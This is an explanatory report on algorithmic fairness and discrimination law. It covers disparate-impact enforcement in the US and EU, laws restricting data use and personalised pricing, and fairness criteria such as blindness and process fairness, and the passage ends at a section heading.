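Only Congress can amend Title VII, although agencies can change how they enforce it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says the June opinion leaves Title VII, private lawsuits and state-law claims unchanged. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines were still in place as of the most recent reports. The agency's agenda projected a final decision to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would withdraw advice without changing the law, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

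Tenants and home buyers can also still sue over disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, and a new HUD rule would not overturn that ruling.

The repeal of the Title VI rules matters more in practice. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private individuals can't sue to enforce agency rules that go further. Only the agencies could enforce those rules. Once an agency repeals them, a parent whose child attends a school where the discipline policy produces a large racial gap has no disparate-impact claim under Title VI.

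The law is least certain on credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact. At least two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule, the second from one of the country's oldest civil rights groups, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group that supports them. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own. A bank that operates nationally may therefore need to keep testing its models for racial gaps.

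Respondents weren't asked about disparate-impact law in any of the surveys, so we can't tell whether the public wants it. Their answers give some support to each side. Most of Nyarko and colleagues' respondents initially wanted a bail tool to ignore race, which fits the executive order's ideal of a colour-blind society. But relevance was the best predictor of fairness judgements in the bail surveys, and disparate impact is the part of discrimination law that can force an employer to prove that a neutral requirement is relevant. As agencies stop enforcing it, employers and lenders will have to justify fewer of the features that people call irrelevant.

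### The European position

EU law has not made a similar retreat. Its directives prohibit indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, though only the bans on race and sex discrimination extend beyond work to goods and services. A 2015 case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at normal height elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice held that the practice could be indirect discrimination even if the company did not intend to discriminate, and that a non-Roma shopkeeper in the district could also complain.

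No single government can undo these rules by changing its enforcement policy, because the directives require every member state to have laws against indirect discrimination. All member states would have to agree to amend the Race Equality Directive. European law on this point is therefore more stable than American law, but this stability comes from the voting procedure and doesn't show that Europeans agree more about indirect discrimination than Americans do. Likewise, a change of president explains the American shift since 2025 much better than a sudden change in public opinion does.

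### Why the law protects some traits

Legal scholars and philosophers have proposed several reasons for protecting certain traits. One is a *history of subordination*. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in 1976 that equal protection should prevent the state from worsening the position of groups that have long been at the bottom of society, above all Black Americans. This explains why race matters more than eye colour, but not why Title VII also protects white people and men, or why Congress protected genetic information before employers had done much harm with it.

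Another is *immutability*, the idea that people shouldn't suffer for something they can't change. Four Supreme Court justices relied on it in a 1973 case about benefits for the husbands of women in the armed forces, reasoning that sex, like race, is an accident of birth. But discrimination law protects religion, which people can change, and no American discrimination statute protects people's parents' arrest records as such, even though nobody can change them. Canadian courts therefore use a broader version, which also covers traits that people could change only with unacceptable harm to their identity.

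The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes *social salience*. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member affects how people treat someone in many areas of life. Race and sex qualify. People whose house number includes a letter do not, because nobody treats them differently at work, in shops or at school. But if many insurers, lenders and employers bought the same data, a previously unnoticed group could begin to face the same disadvantage from all of them.

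These theories differ on some traits, but none makes a trait's protection depend on whether most people think its use is unfair. Public attitudes matter to social salience only as evidence of how people treat a group. A trait can be highly salient in a society where most people approve of discriminating based on it, and protection is then especially important.

American constitutional law has a related argument for going against the majority. In a 1938 footnote, the Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop the ordinary political process from protecting them, so judges should look more closely at laws that affect them. On this view, requiring broad agreement would deny protection to the groups that most need it. In 1944, for example, fewer than half of white Americans supported an equal chance at a job for Black Americans.

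Public agreement still influences which traits the law protects, because elected legislators write the statutes. A proposal to protect people from the use of their grocery data could pass if enough voters wanted it. Its supporters would have trouble defending it with any of these theories, since grocery shoppers are not a historically oppressed or socially salient group and can change what they buy. They would do better to argue that the data are private or irrelevant, but those are reasons for a different kind of law.

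## Which laws restrict data beyond protected traits, and where do they stop?

Several laws restrict data because it is irrelevant, unreliable or private, without mentioning protected traits such as race or sex. An objection to using certain data can therefore fall outside discrimination law and still be covered by another law. But most of these laws apply to a single setting, such as a trial or a grocery shop, and some only regulate how a firm handles a feature, not whether it may use it.

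### Relevance in court

Two of the latent properties in the 2018 bail survey, relevance and reliability, came from rules on admissible evidence. In American federal courts, evidence is relevant under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Almost any feature with some predictive value would meet that standard.

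Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 404 generally stops prosecutors from using a defendant's character or earlier crimes to argue that he acted in character this time. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that such evidence is relevant but is kept out for fear that jurors would give it too much weight. The rules thus separate the objection that evidence proves nothing from the objection that it shouldn't count. Survey respondents may have merged the two when they called a feature irrelevant.

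For reliability, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to rely on sufficient facts and sound methods.

The survey asked about bail decisions, but Rule 1101 exempts bail hearings and sentencing from nearly all of these rules. A federal judge deciding on bail may therefore consider information that a jury would never hear. Unlike a trial, a bail hearing requires the judge to predict what a person will do, which is hard without considering the person's record and character.

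### Accurate files

The lender in the first section bought address histories from a broker who often mixed up people with the same name. Discrimination law gave applicants no remedy, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 might. The Act requires companies that sell information about people for decisions on credit, insurance or jobs to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". If an applicant disputes an entry, the company usually has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it can't verify. A lender that refuses a loan because of such a report must tell the applicant and name the company that supplied it. Most negative entries expire after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, but criminal convictions can stay on file indefinitely.

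People cannot always claim damages for false information in their credit files. TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus, used to flag consumers whose names matched a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, without checking dates of birth. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of a false match, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In 2021, the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the other people's reports to any business.

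The act also requires data to be accurate but doesn't require it to be relevant. A broker that sold lenders an accurate list of someone's groceries would satisfy the accuracy duty.

### Data from the wrong context

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to banning irrelevant data. Since February 2025, it has restricted "social scoring", which means using AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such scoring is banned if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban covers private companies as well as governments.

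Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers, for example, a life insurer that sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank. A car insurer may still charge more if a tracker records speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate. Similarly, many of Kiviat's respondents accepted a device that records braking, but most rejected a lender's use of speeding tickets.

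It is hard to say which contexts are "unrelated". A life insurer could argue that spending on alcohol and gym membership is related to life expectancy. If a correlation is enough to relate two contexts, the ban covers almost nothing, because companies rarely want data that don't correlate with what they are trying to predict. Otherwise, someone has to decide which correlations make sense, and people disagree about that. The Commission has issued guidelines, but they don't bind the courts.

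The act also bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Its preamble gives examples of such characteristics, including place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Some of these resemble features in the bail survey, where most workers objected to neighbourhood data and opinion was split on personality.

However, the ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the word "solely" narrows the ban further. COMPAS takes criminal records into account, and judges use it after an arrest. A European court could therefore probably use a similar tool, including its questions about school, although the act's separate rules for high-risk systems would apply.

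### Privacy

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, restricts how organisations use personal data whether or not anyone can show that they were treated worse than somebody else. Under its principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as its link to the original purpose, the context in which the organisation collected the data, and the consequences for the person. A supermarket that sold its loyalty-card records to a lender would probably break this rule unless its customers had consented.

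*Data minimisation* requires data to be relevant to its purpose and limited to what that purpose requires. The French railway company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company didn't need this information to sell train tickets, since it could address customers politely without it.

Both principles depend on a purpose the organisation chooses. If a lender's purpose is to predict repayment and grocery data improve its predictions, the lender can argue that the data are necessary. Consent can also authorise a new use. It must be freely given, but a person who urgently needs a loan is poorly placed to refuse.

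The EU has partly closed this gap for consumer credit. A 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, limits checks on borrowers to relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Lenders may not take this information from social networks. This turns one of the objections in Kiviat's survey into EU law.

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, and some states are wary of outright bans. California's governor vetoed a bill to ban the sale of geolocation, biometric and other sensitive data, calling a "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

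### Credit scores in car insurance

California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar car insurers from using credit files, which American insurers began to use widely in the 1990s. California's rule goes back to a 1988 ballot measure, Proposition 103, which made a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience the main factors in the premium. Regulators can approve other factors only if those factors are substantially related to the risk of loss. Maryland lets car insurers consider credit when they price a new policy, but not when they decide whether to renew one. Most other states allow credit scores, with conditions.

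In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Kiviat studied how state policymakers argued about these scores. Insurers had statistics showing that people with low scores cost them more in claims, but many policymakers also wanted to know why somebody who pays bills late should be more likely to crash a car. Insurers and their allies replied that people who are careful with money are also careful drivers. This made the correlation seem to reflect character, so charging irresponsible people more seemed acceptable.

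But some people have bad credit because they fell ill or lost a job. Many states therefore require or allow exceptions, often following a model law by the National Council of Insurance Legislators. The events that the model law excuses include serious illness, divorce, identity theft, job loss and military service overseas.

These exceptions make sense only if credit scores predict claims because they reveal responsibility, and nobody had established that. A 2007 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that the scores do predict claims but could not determine why. Another possibility is that people with little money file claims for minor damage, such as a dented door, that others can afford to fix themselves. In that case, the scores partly measure wealth, and the exceptions help a well-paid person who had an expensive divorce but not a careful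 driver who has always been poor.

Kiviat's survey respondents reasoned much as the policymakers did, but only about a third thought it fair for a car insurer to use credit scores. Most states have not banned the practice, perhaps partly because a ban would raise premiums for drivers with good credit, who would notice the increase. Regulators also can't always impose a ban without the legislature. Washington's insurance commissioner adopted a temporary ban in 2022, and a judge struck it down within months because the legislature had authorised credit scoring.

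### State laws on personalised pricing

In 2025, New York passed the first broad state law on personalised pricing. The law allows the practice, but a shop that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display a notice saying so. The notice need not mention which data the shop used or what other customers pay. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on the grounds that the law forced shops to speak against their will. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month.

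In 2026, legislators turned to bans. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more than 100 bills that year, and its *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) describes three new state laws.

| State | What the ban covers | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Untaxed food from large shops and delivery services | Using personal data to charge a consumer more | Attorney general, after giving the firm 45 days to comply | October 2026 |
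| Connecticut | Retail goods and delivery services | Customised prices based on data collected through technology such as device tracking | Attorney general | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries, including household and pet products | Prices that vary because an algorithm uses personal data | Attorney general and individual shoppers | August 2027 |

Maryland's law is the easiest to get around, because it forbids only higher prices and allows promotional offers. Suppose a shop wants to charge Ann $5 for coffee and Ben $4, because it infers from its data that Ben would otherwise go elsewhere. It can set the price at $5 for everyone and send Ben a $1 coupon. The law firm BCLP doubts whether Maryland's law will work as a ban in practice. New Jersey's law covers both higher and lower prices and allows discounts only if their conditions are public and apply uniformly, so a secret coupon for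 Ben would probably be illegal there.

Connecticut also requires other businesses to give notice when they use personal data to raise a price. New York requires notice of any price difference due to personal data, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, so customers learn less under Connecticut's rule.

Other proposals stalled or remained undecided. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill to ban setting prices with data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history or income. Discounts for groups such as seniors and teachers would still be legal, according to Godoy's *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (2026). The bill had not become law when Greenberg Traurig published *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* in September. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council has since voted overwhelmingly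 for its own ban. Colorado's legislature also passed a measure. It was awaiting the governor's signature in May, according to Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026), but it isn't among the laws that FPF listed in August.

California came close to banning surveillance pricing. The state Assembly approved a ban covering most retailers by 42 votes to 21 in May, and the Senate approved an amended version by 22 to 14 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly then let the bill die without a final vote. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, blames scaremongering about the effect on small businesses in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies*. The bill failed even though large majorities tell pollsters they dislike the practice and, as Gizmodo reports, US senators from both parties criticised the practice at a hearing in Washington that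 month.

### The FTC's draft statement

On 19 August 2026, the FTC published a draft, *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), explaining how it would apply existing consumer protection law to personalised pricing. The draft starts from the premise that Congress has not given the agency power to ban the practice outright, so it can act only against deceptive or unfair conduct.

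A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC argues that people who see a price on a shelf or a website expect everyone else to see the same one. A shop that secretly personalises the price therefore misleads them, and they lose the chance to go elsewhere or use a private browser window. To avoid misleading them, the shop should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data involved. It would not be enough to say that a price was "specially selected", but it probably would be enough to say that the price reflects an estimate of what the customer is willing to pay, based on earlier purchases through the same account.

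*Unfair* has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. To be unfair in law, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the statute, the FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair. So personalised pricing isn't legally unfair just because nearly 80% of voters in a poll call it unfair.

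The FTC gives several examples of practices that would worry it if a firm didn't disclose them. A grocery chain charges a customer more for milk because its data show that several children live in the house. A hotel raises its price for someone travelling to a funeral, and a rideshare company does the same for a passenger with a medical emergency. Some of these could overlap with discrimination law, since children and illness are linked to protected traits in some settings. But bereavement is not a protected trait, and the hotel's prediction that a mourner will pay more is accurate. It seems wrong because the hotel is taking advantage of the mourner's need, and neither better data nor equal treatment of groups would fix that.

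The draft does not cover two large areas. First, in a footnote, the FTC declines to take a position on whether some practices are unfair even when a firm fully discloses them, and these could include the hotel's. Second, the FTC regards insurance and credit as products whose prices properly depend on the individual. Reporting and notice duties already apply to these products, including the notice the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires when a report leads to a higher price.

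Another weakness of relying on what consumers expect is that personalised pricing might become easier to defend simply by becoming common. If most shops personalised their prices and everybody knew it, customers would no longer expect to pay the same as their neighbours, and shops that didn't disclose the practice would mislead fewer of them.

The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the draft by two votes to none, and it invited comments. It later extended the deadline to 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Critics made opposing requests. EPIC, a privacy group, and its allies urged the agency to treat personalized pricing itself as unfair, and *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, called for limits on how businesses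 may use personal data. The technology trade group NetChoice asked the FTC to withdraw the draft, saying the draft lacked evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026).

NetChoice has a point about the evidence, since the FTC wrote in the draft that nobody knows how common the practice is. On 28 October, a month after comments closed, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, rideshare companies and food-delivery firms to hand over detailed information about it, so the agency was evidently still trying to learn how the practice works. Even a final version of the draft would not bind the courts or the agency, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a firm broke an existing law.

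### Why a longer list of banned features is hard to write

The same feature can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. Most people accept that lenders use credit scores, but several states, including California and Illinois, restrict their use by employers. Nearly everyone in the bail survey thought a judge should see a defendant's criminal record, but many states and cities forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job applications. A legislature therefore can't add "credit score" to a general list the way it can "race". It has to decide separately for each use, which takes time and gives each industry a chance to lobby for an exemption.

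A firm can also replace a banned feature with a correlated one. Suppose drivers with poor credit scores cost an insurer $1,200 a year and drivers with good scores cost $800, and that there are equally many of each. The state bans credit scores, so the insurer sets prices by whether people pay monthly or once a year. If 80% of monthly payers and 20% of annual payers have poor scores, their average costs are as follows:

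- monthly payers: 0.8 × $1,200 + 0.2 × $800 = $1,120
- annual payers: 0.2 × $1,200 + 0.8 × $800 = $880

Drivers with poor scores now pay $1,072 on average and those with good scores pay $928, so the ban has narrowed the gap from $400 to $144. But the price for a driver with a good score who pays monthly has risen from $800 to $1,120. To close the remaining gap, the legislature would also have to ban the use of payment schedules in pricing, and then any other substitute the insurer found.

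Since 2020, Michigan has barred car insurers from using postcodes and credit scores, but they may still divide the state into other territories and use "insurance scores" that draw on credit files.

Restricting data that isn't a protected trait can lead decision-makers to rely on a protected trait instead. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after both places banned questions about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that dropped the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more afterwards. Once they could no longer ask, some employers apparently assumed that Black applicants had criminal records. The bans thus seem to have increased unlawful racial discrimination.

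Instead of listing features, legislators can write an open standard, such as "relevant", "necessary" or "disproportionate". That makes the rule harder to dodge, but firms don't know in advance what it forbids. Connecticut, for example, allows price differences due to "justifiable" differences in cost, and a delivery company may not find out what that means until the attorney general objects. Small firms, which are less able than large ones to pay for legal advice, may give up harmless practices to be safe.

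Disclosure is easier to agree on because it leaves personalised pricing legal. It helps customers who can shop around, but not a passenger who needs to reach a hospital quickly. It also would not satisfy people who think the practice is wrong in itself. Truth in Advertising, a consumer advocacy group, made this last point to the FTC (*With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line*, 2026).

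Finally, in many cases the public has no clear view for legislators to turn into law. Kiviat's respondents split almost evenly over whether a lender may consider a person's past addresses, and liberals and conservatives disagree about using juvenile records in bail decisions, so a law on either would have to take sides.

### Groups that no legislator has thought of

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, argues that no list could keep up with algorithms. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), she points out that they sort people into groups that don't correspond to any protected trait. Some of these groups are familiar, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others are ones people wouldn't normally recognize as groups, such as users of a particular web browser or people who scroll at a certain speed. An algorithm could deny any of these groups loans or jobs,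 and existing discrimination law would usually not help them unless the group overlapped with a protected one.

Such groups lack the history of oppression and the social salience that scholars use to explain why race and sex are protected. Wachter bases the case for protecting them on immutability instead. People can change their browser, but they have no reason to if they don't know it affects the decision. They don't know which group an algorithm has put them in, the group may have no name, and its boundaries may shift when the developer retrains the model. For a person refused a loan, membership is in practice as hard to escape as an inborn trait. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and proposes that discrimination law should cover it, because it stops people from pursuing important goals much as discrimination based on inborn traits does.

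One objection to protecting the groups that statistical models create is that too many groups would qualify. Nearly every such model, including a conventional credit score, sorts people in ways they can't see. If all the resulting groups deserve protection, discrimination law becomes a general duty to justify decisions and may lose its particular concern with racism and sexism. Claimants would also struggle to prove that their group did worse than others if nobody can say who belongs to it.

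Wachter could limit the protection to important goods such as loans, jobs and housing, and let firms defend criteria that they have good reason to use. But the duty to give a good reason would then provide most of the protection, and the idea of a group would add little. A person refused a loan because of her browser has the same complaint whether or not anyone else uses it.

An earlier proposal by Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), doesn't rely on groups. Before drawing important conclusions about people from their data, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the conclusion, why the conclusion is relevant to the decision, and whether its data and methods are accurate. This is closer to what survey respondents complain about. But the standard is open-ended, so a regulator would still have to decide which explanations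 are good enough.

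## What follows for fairness criteria that leave out sensitive attributes?

Legislators struggle to specify which data are acceptable, and so do developers when they choose a fairness criterion. Fairness criteria can leave out sensitive attributes in two different ways. Blindness names these attributes and bars the program from using them. Individual fairness and process fairness don't mention groups, so by themselves they neither bar the program from using race nor compare outcomes for people of different races.

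Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, define blindness by splitting what a program knows about a person, *x*, into the sensitive attributes, *x*ₚ, and everything else, *x*ᵤ. A decision rule *f* is blind if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) whenever *x*ᵤ = *x*′ᵤ.

Two applicants who differ only in race must therefore get the same answer.

Individual fairness, |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), requires that two people's scores differ by no more than the distance *d* between them. If *d* is zero for any two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, they must get the same score, so the program is blind to that attribute. But if *d* is above zero for people who differ only in sex, the program may use sex. Process fairness, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define it, is the share of people who accept every feature the program uses. A program that uses race could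 do well on this measure if most people accepted its use of race.

### What blindness leaves in

The lender in the first section satisfied blindness by deleting the race column, and would still satisfy it after adding phone-number digits and grocery purchases, because the formula puts no limits on *x*ᵤ. Most people in the surveys want a program to ignore race, but many also object to features that blindness permits.

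In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the philosopher Hinsch (2026) argues that blindness wrongly treats discrimination as the use of a few listed traits. People also lose out because of their social background, education or lifestyle, and algorithms sort them into narrow groups that nobody disadvantaged before. Hinsch thinks that whether a characteristic justifies unequal treatment depends on the purpose of the decision. Kiviat's respondents seem to agree about speeding tickets, which they accepted for car insurance but not for loans. They made no such exception for race, so they would probably reject Hinsch's further claim that the line between protected and unprotected traits has no fundamental moral importance.

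The other familiar problem is that the remaining data can act as proxies for the omitted attributes. Liang, Lu and Mu (2022), in *Algorithm Design*, cite research showing that consumption patterns reveal people's gender almost perfectly and their race fairly accurately. A lender with detailed shopping records could therefore delete the gender and race columns and still recover most of the information in them.

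Banning proxies as well would require deciding which features count as proxies. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every feature in common use correlates with a protected trait, and that some strongly correlated features, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate. They add that a bank can discriminate by using too little information. If it judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history, it will refuse creditworthy people from minority groups who live in high-risk areas.

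### A blind program that detains low-risk women

Suppose a bail program gives men and women with similar records the same score. Among defendants with one particular score, 45% of the men and 30% of the women would reoffend if released. Men make up 80% of these defendants, and the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is at least 40%. A program that ignores sex can do no better than the average for everyone with that score:

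0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%.

The court therefore detains the women, although their own rate is ten points below the threshold. If the program used sex, the court would detain the men and release the women.

Out of 1,000 such defendants, 200 are women. If all 200 were released, 60 would reoffend and 140 would not. Under Corbett-Davies and Goel's method of weighing these outcomes, a 40% threshold makes sense if preventing one crime does 2.5 times as much good as detaining one person does harm. By that standard, detaining the women does 200 units of harm and 150 units of good, so the court does more harm than good by its own values.

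The result depends on the share of defendants who are men. If men made up 60%, the blind estimate would be 39%, and the court would release everyone, including men whose risk is above the threshold. In this example, a blind court detains the women only if men make up at least two-thirds of the defendants.

The numbers are invented, but COMPAS scores in Broward County show the same pattern. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) likewise concludes that COMPAS treats women too harshly and men too gently. The exact rates are less certain, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found fewer reoffenders after correcting the widely used two-year data.

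Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court approved this in *State v. Loomis* (2016) on the grounds that it makes the assessments more accurate. Eric Loomis had argued that using gender violated his right to due process. The court did not decide whether using gender violated equal protection.

Leaving out race and ethnicity can hurt several groups at once. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from the health records of 18,000 Americans. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds 1.5%. A model without race or ethnicity estimates a risk of 1.15% for a slim 30-year-old Asian patient, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. For a slim 40-year-old white patient, it estimates 1.9%, although the true rate is 1.3%. With this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients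 would miss a screening that would probably benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have one that isn't worthwhile.

### The case for blindness

These examples show that blindness sometimes does harm, but using a sensitive attribute can do harm too. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that blindness can narrow the gap between groups with little or no loss of accuracy. This is partly because a yes-or-no decision can magnify a small difference in risk.

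A lender might have two equally large groups of applicants, one in which 51% would repay and one in which 49% would. If the lender knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, it will approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and 51% of its decisions will be right. If it doesn't know the groups, it will give every applicant the average chance of 50% and approve them all, and 50% of its decisions will be right. Leaving out group membership therefore lowers this lender's accuracy by one percentage point and removes a 100-point gap in approval rates.

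Real models use more information, so the effect is usually smaller. But Höltgen and Oliver report that blind models were almost as accurate as others on several data sets and treated the groups more equally. The same was true in their case study of a model that assigned unemployed people to job training. They link this to *model multiplicity*, which means that different models can be about equally accurate and still treat people very differently. If a blind model is about as accurate as the alternatives, a developer has little reason to use gender for the sake of accuracy.

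The two sets of results are compatible. In the bail example, using sex helps women because they are the lower-risk group. In a labour market where women have worse prospects, a model that uses gender may lower their scores, and blindness protects them. Liang and colleagues prove a more general result. In their model, a regulator chooses which inputs to allow, and someone else builds the most accurate algorithm from them. The regulator may care about accuracy, equal errors or any mixture of the two. All such regulators would rather allow group membership as an input if and only if the other inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that the best algorithm for each group makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. Liang and colleagues say it is hard to predict how often real data meet this condition.

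Other reasons for blindness don't depend on error rates. Anyone can check whether a sensitive attribute is on the list of inputs without understanding the model. A model that predicts arrests accurately may also do so partly by reproducing the bias of the police. Where officers arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same offence, a model that uses race to predict arrests may learn to rate Black defendants as riskier than they are. Removing race doesn't eliminate this problem, since the other features carry some of the same bias, but it stops the model from using race directly.

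Höltgen and Oliver don't claim that leaving out protected traits is enough to prevent discrimination, but they recommend that developers who use one give a "clear and well-founded justification". A Wisconsin court could point to the lower reoffending rate among women, whereas a lender that gains one point of accuracy would have a much weaker case.

### A score for process fairness

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured process fairness using their companion survey to the 2018 bail survey. Workers had judged whether each of nine features was fair to use at all, whether it was fair to use if it raised accuracy, and whether it was fair to use if it raised disparity between groups. The researchers call these measures *feature-apriori*, *feature-accuracy* and *feature-disparity* fairness.

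The 2018 paper presents most of its results in charts. An earlier version, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016), gives exact figures from the smaller survey that Nyarko and colleagues cite, in which 100 workers answered similar questions.

| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair if it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |
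| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |

A program's score is the share of people who accept all its features. If *U* is everyone in the survey and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the sets of people who accept each of the program's *k* features, then

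process fairness = |*U*₁ ∩ *U*₂ ∩ … ∩ *U*ₖ| / |*U*|.

Suppose nine out of ten people accept the use of criminal records, six accept work history, and five accept both. A program that uses both scores 0.5. Adding a feature can lower the score but never raise it, so a program that uses race could score no more than 0.21 in the 2016 survey.

The accuracy version of the score uses people's answers to the second question for features that raise accuracy, and their answers to the first question for the rest. The disparity version works the same way with the third question. To find out whether a feature raises accuracy, the researchers in 2018 compared a program that used only that feature with one that used none. This test is lenient because a feature can pass it and still add nothing to a program that already has better information.

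The researchers trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of the nine features, including the one with no features. The table shows three of the results from the 2016 version.

| Program | Correct predictions | People who accept every feature |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 55.56% | 100% |
| Prior offences only | 63.04% | 95% |
| Most accurate program | 68.06% | 12% |

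The most accurate program used age, sex, race, prior offences and two kinds of juvenile offence. Replacing it with the program that uses only prior offences lowers accuracy by five percentage points, about 40% of the most accurate program's gain over using no features.

In 2018, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also searched for the most accurate program that at most a set share of people would reject. If nobody may reject it, the program can't use any features. As the limit rises, the search first adds prior offences and then details of the charge, which help only slightly. Once the limit reaches 55%, the search drops some of these features and adds age, and accuracy jumps. Much of the trade-off between accuracy and approval in these data therefore involves age, a protected trait, rather than the kind of lawful feature that people rejected in the bail survey.

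Checking every combination isn't practical with many features. The researchers' second data set, on police stops in New York, has 30 features for predicting whether someone is carrying an illegal weapon, which allow more than a billion combinations. They therefore used a faster method that relies on *submodularity*. Here, this means that a disputed feature lowers the score less if the program already uses other disputed features, because some of the people who object to it have already rejected the program. The fast method came very close to the best possible result on the nine features and on 16 of the New York features, where the researchers could check it.

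This property also exposes a weakness in the score. Once a program uses race, adding gender and age lowers its score very little. Someone who mildly dislikes one minor feature counts as much as someone who is appalled by all of them, and the score doesn't reflect how heavily the program relies on each feature.

In both data sets, programs that most people accepted also had small racial gaps in their error rates. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the accepted features happened to be only weakly related to race, and they don't expect this to hold everywhere. But programs with small gaps weren't always acceptable to people. In the 2016 analysis, a developer who checked only the racial gap would have approved the most accurate program because its gap was fairly small, even though 88% of people rejected at least one of its features.

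### What happens when people disagree about features

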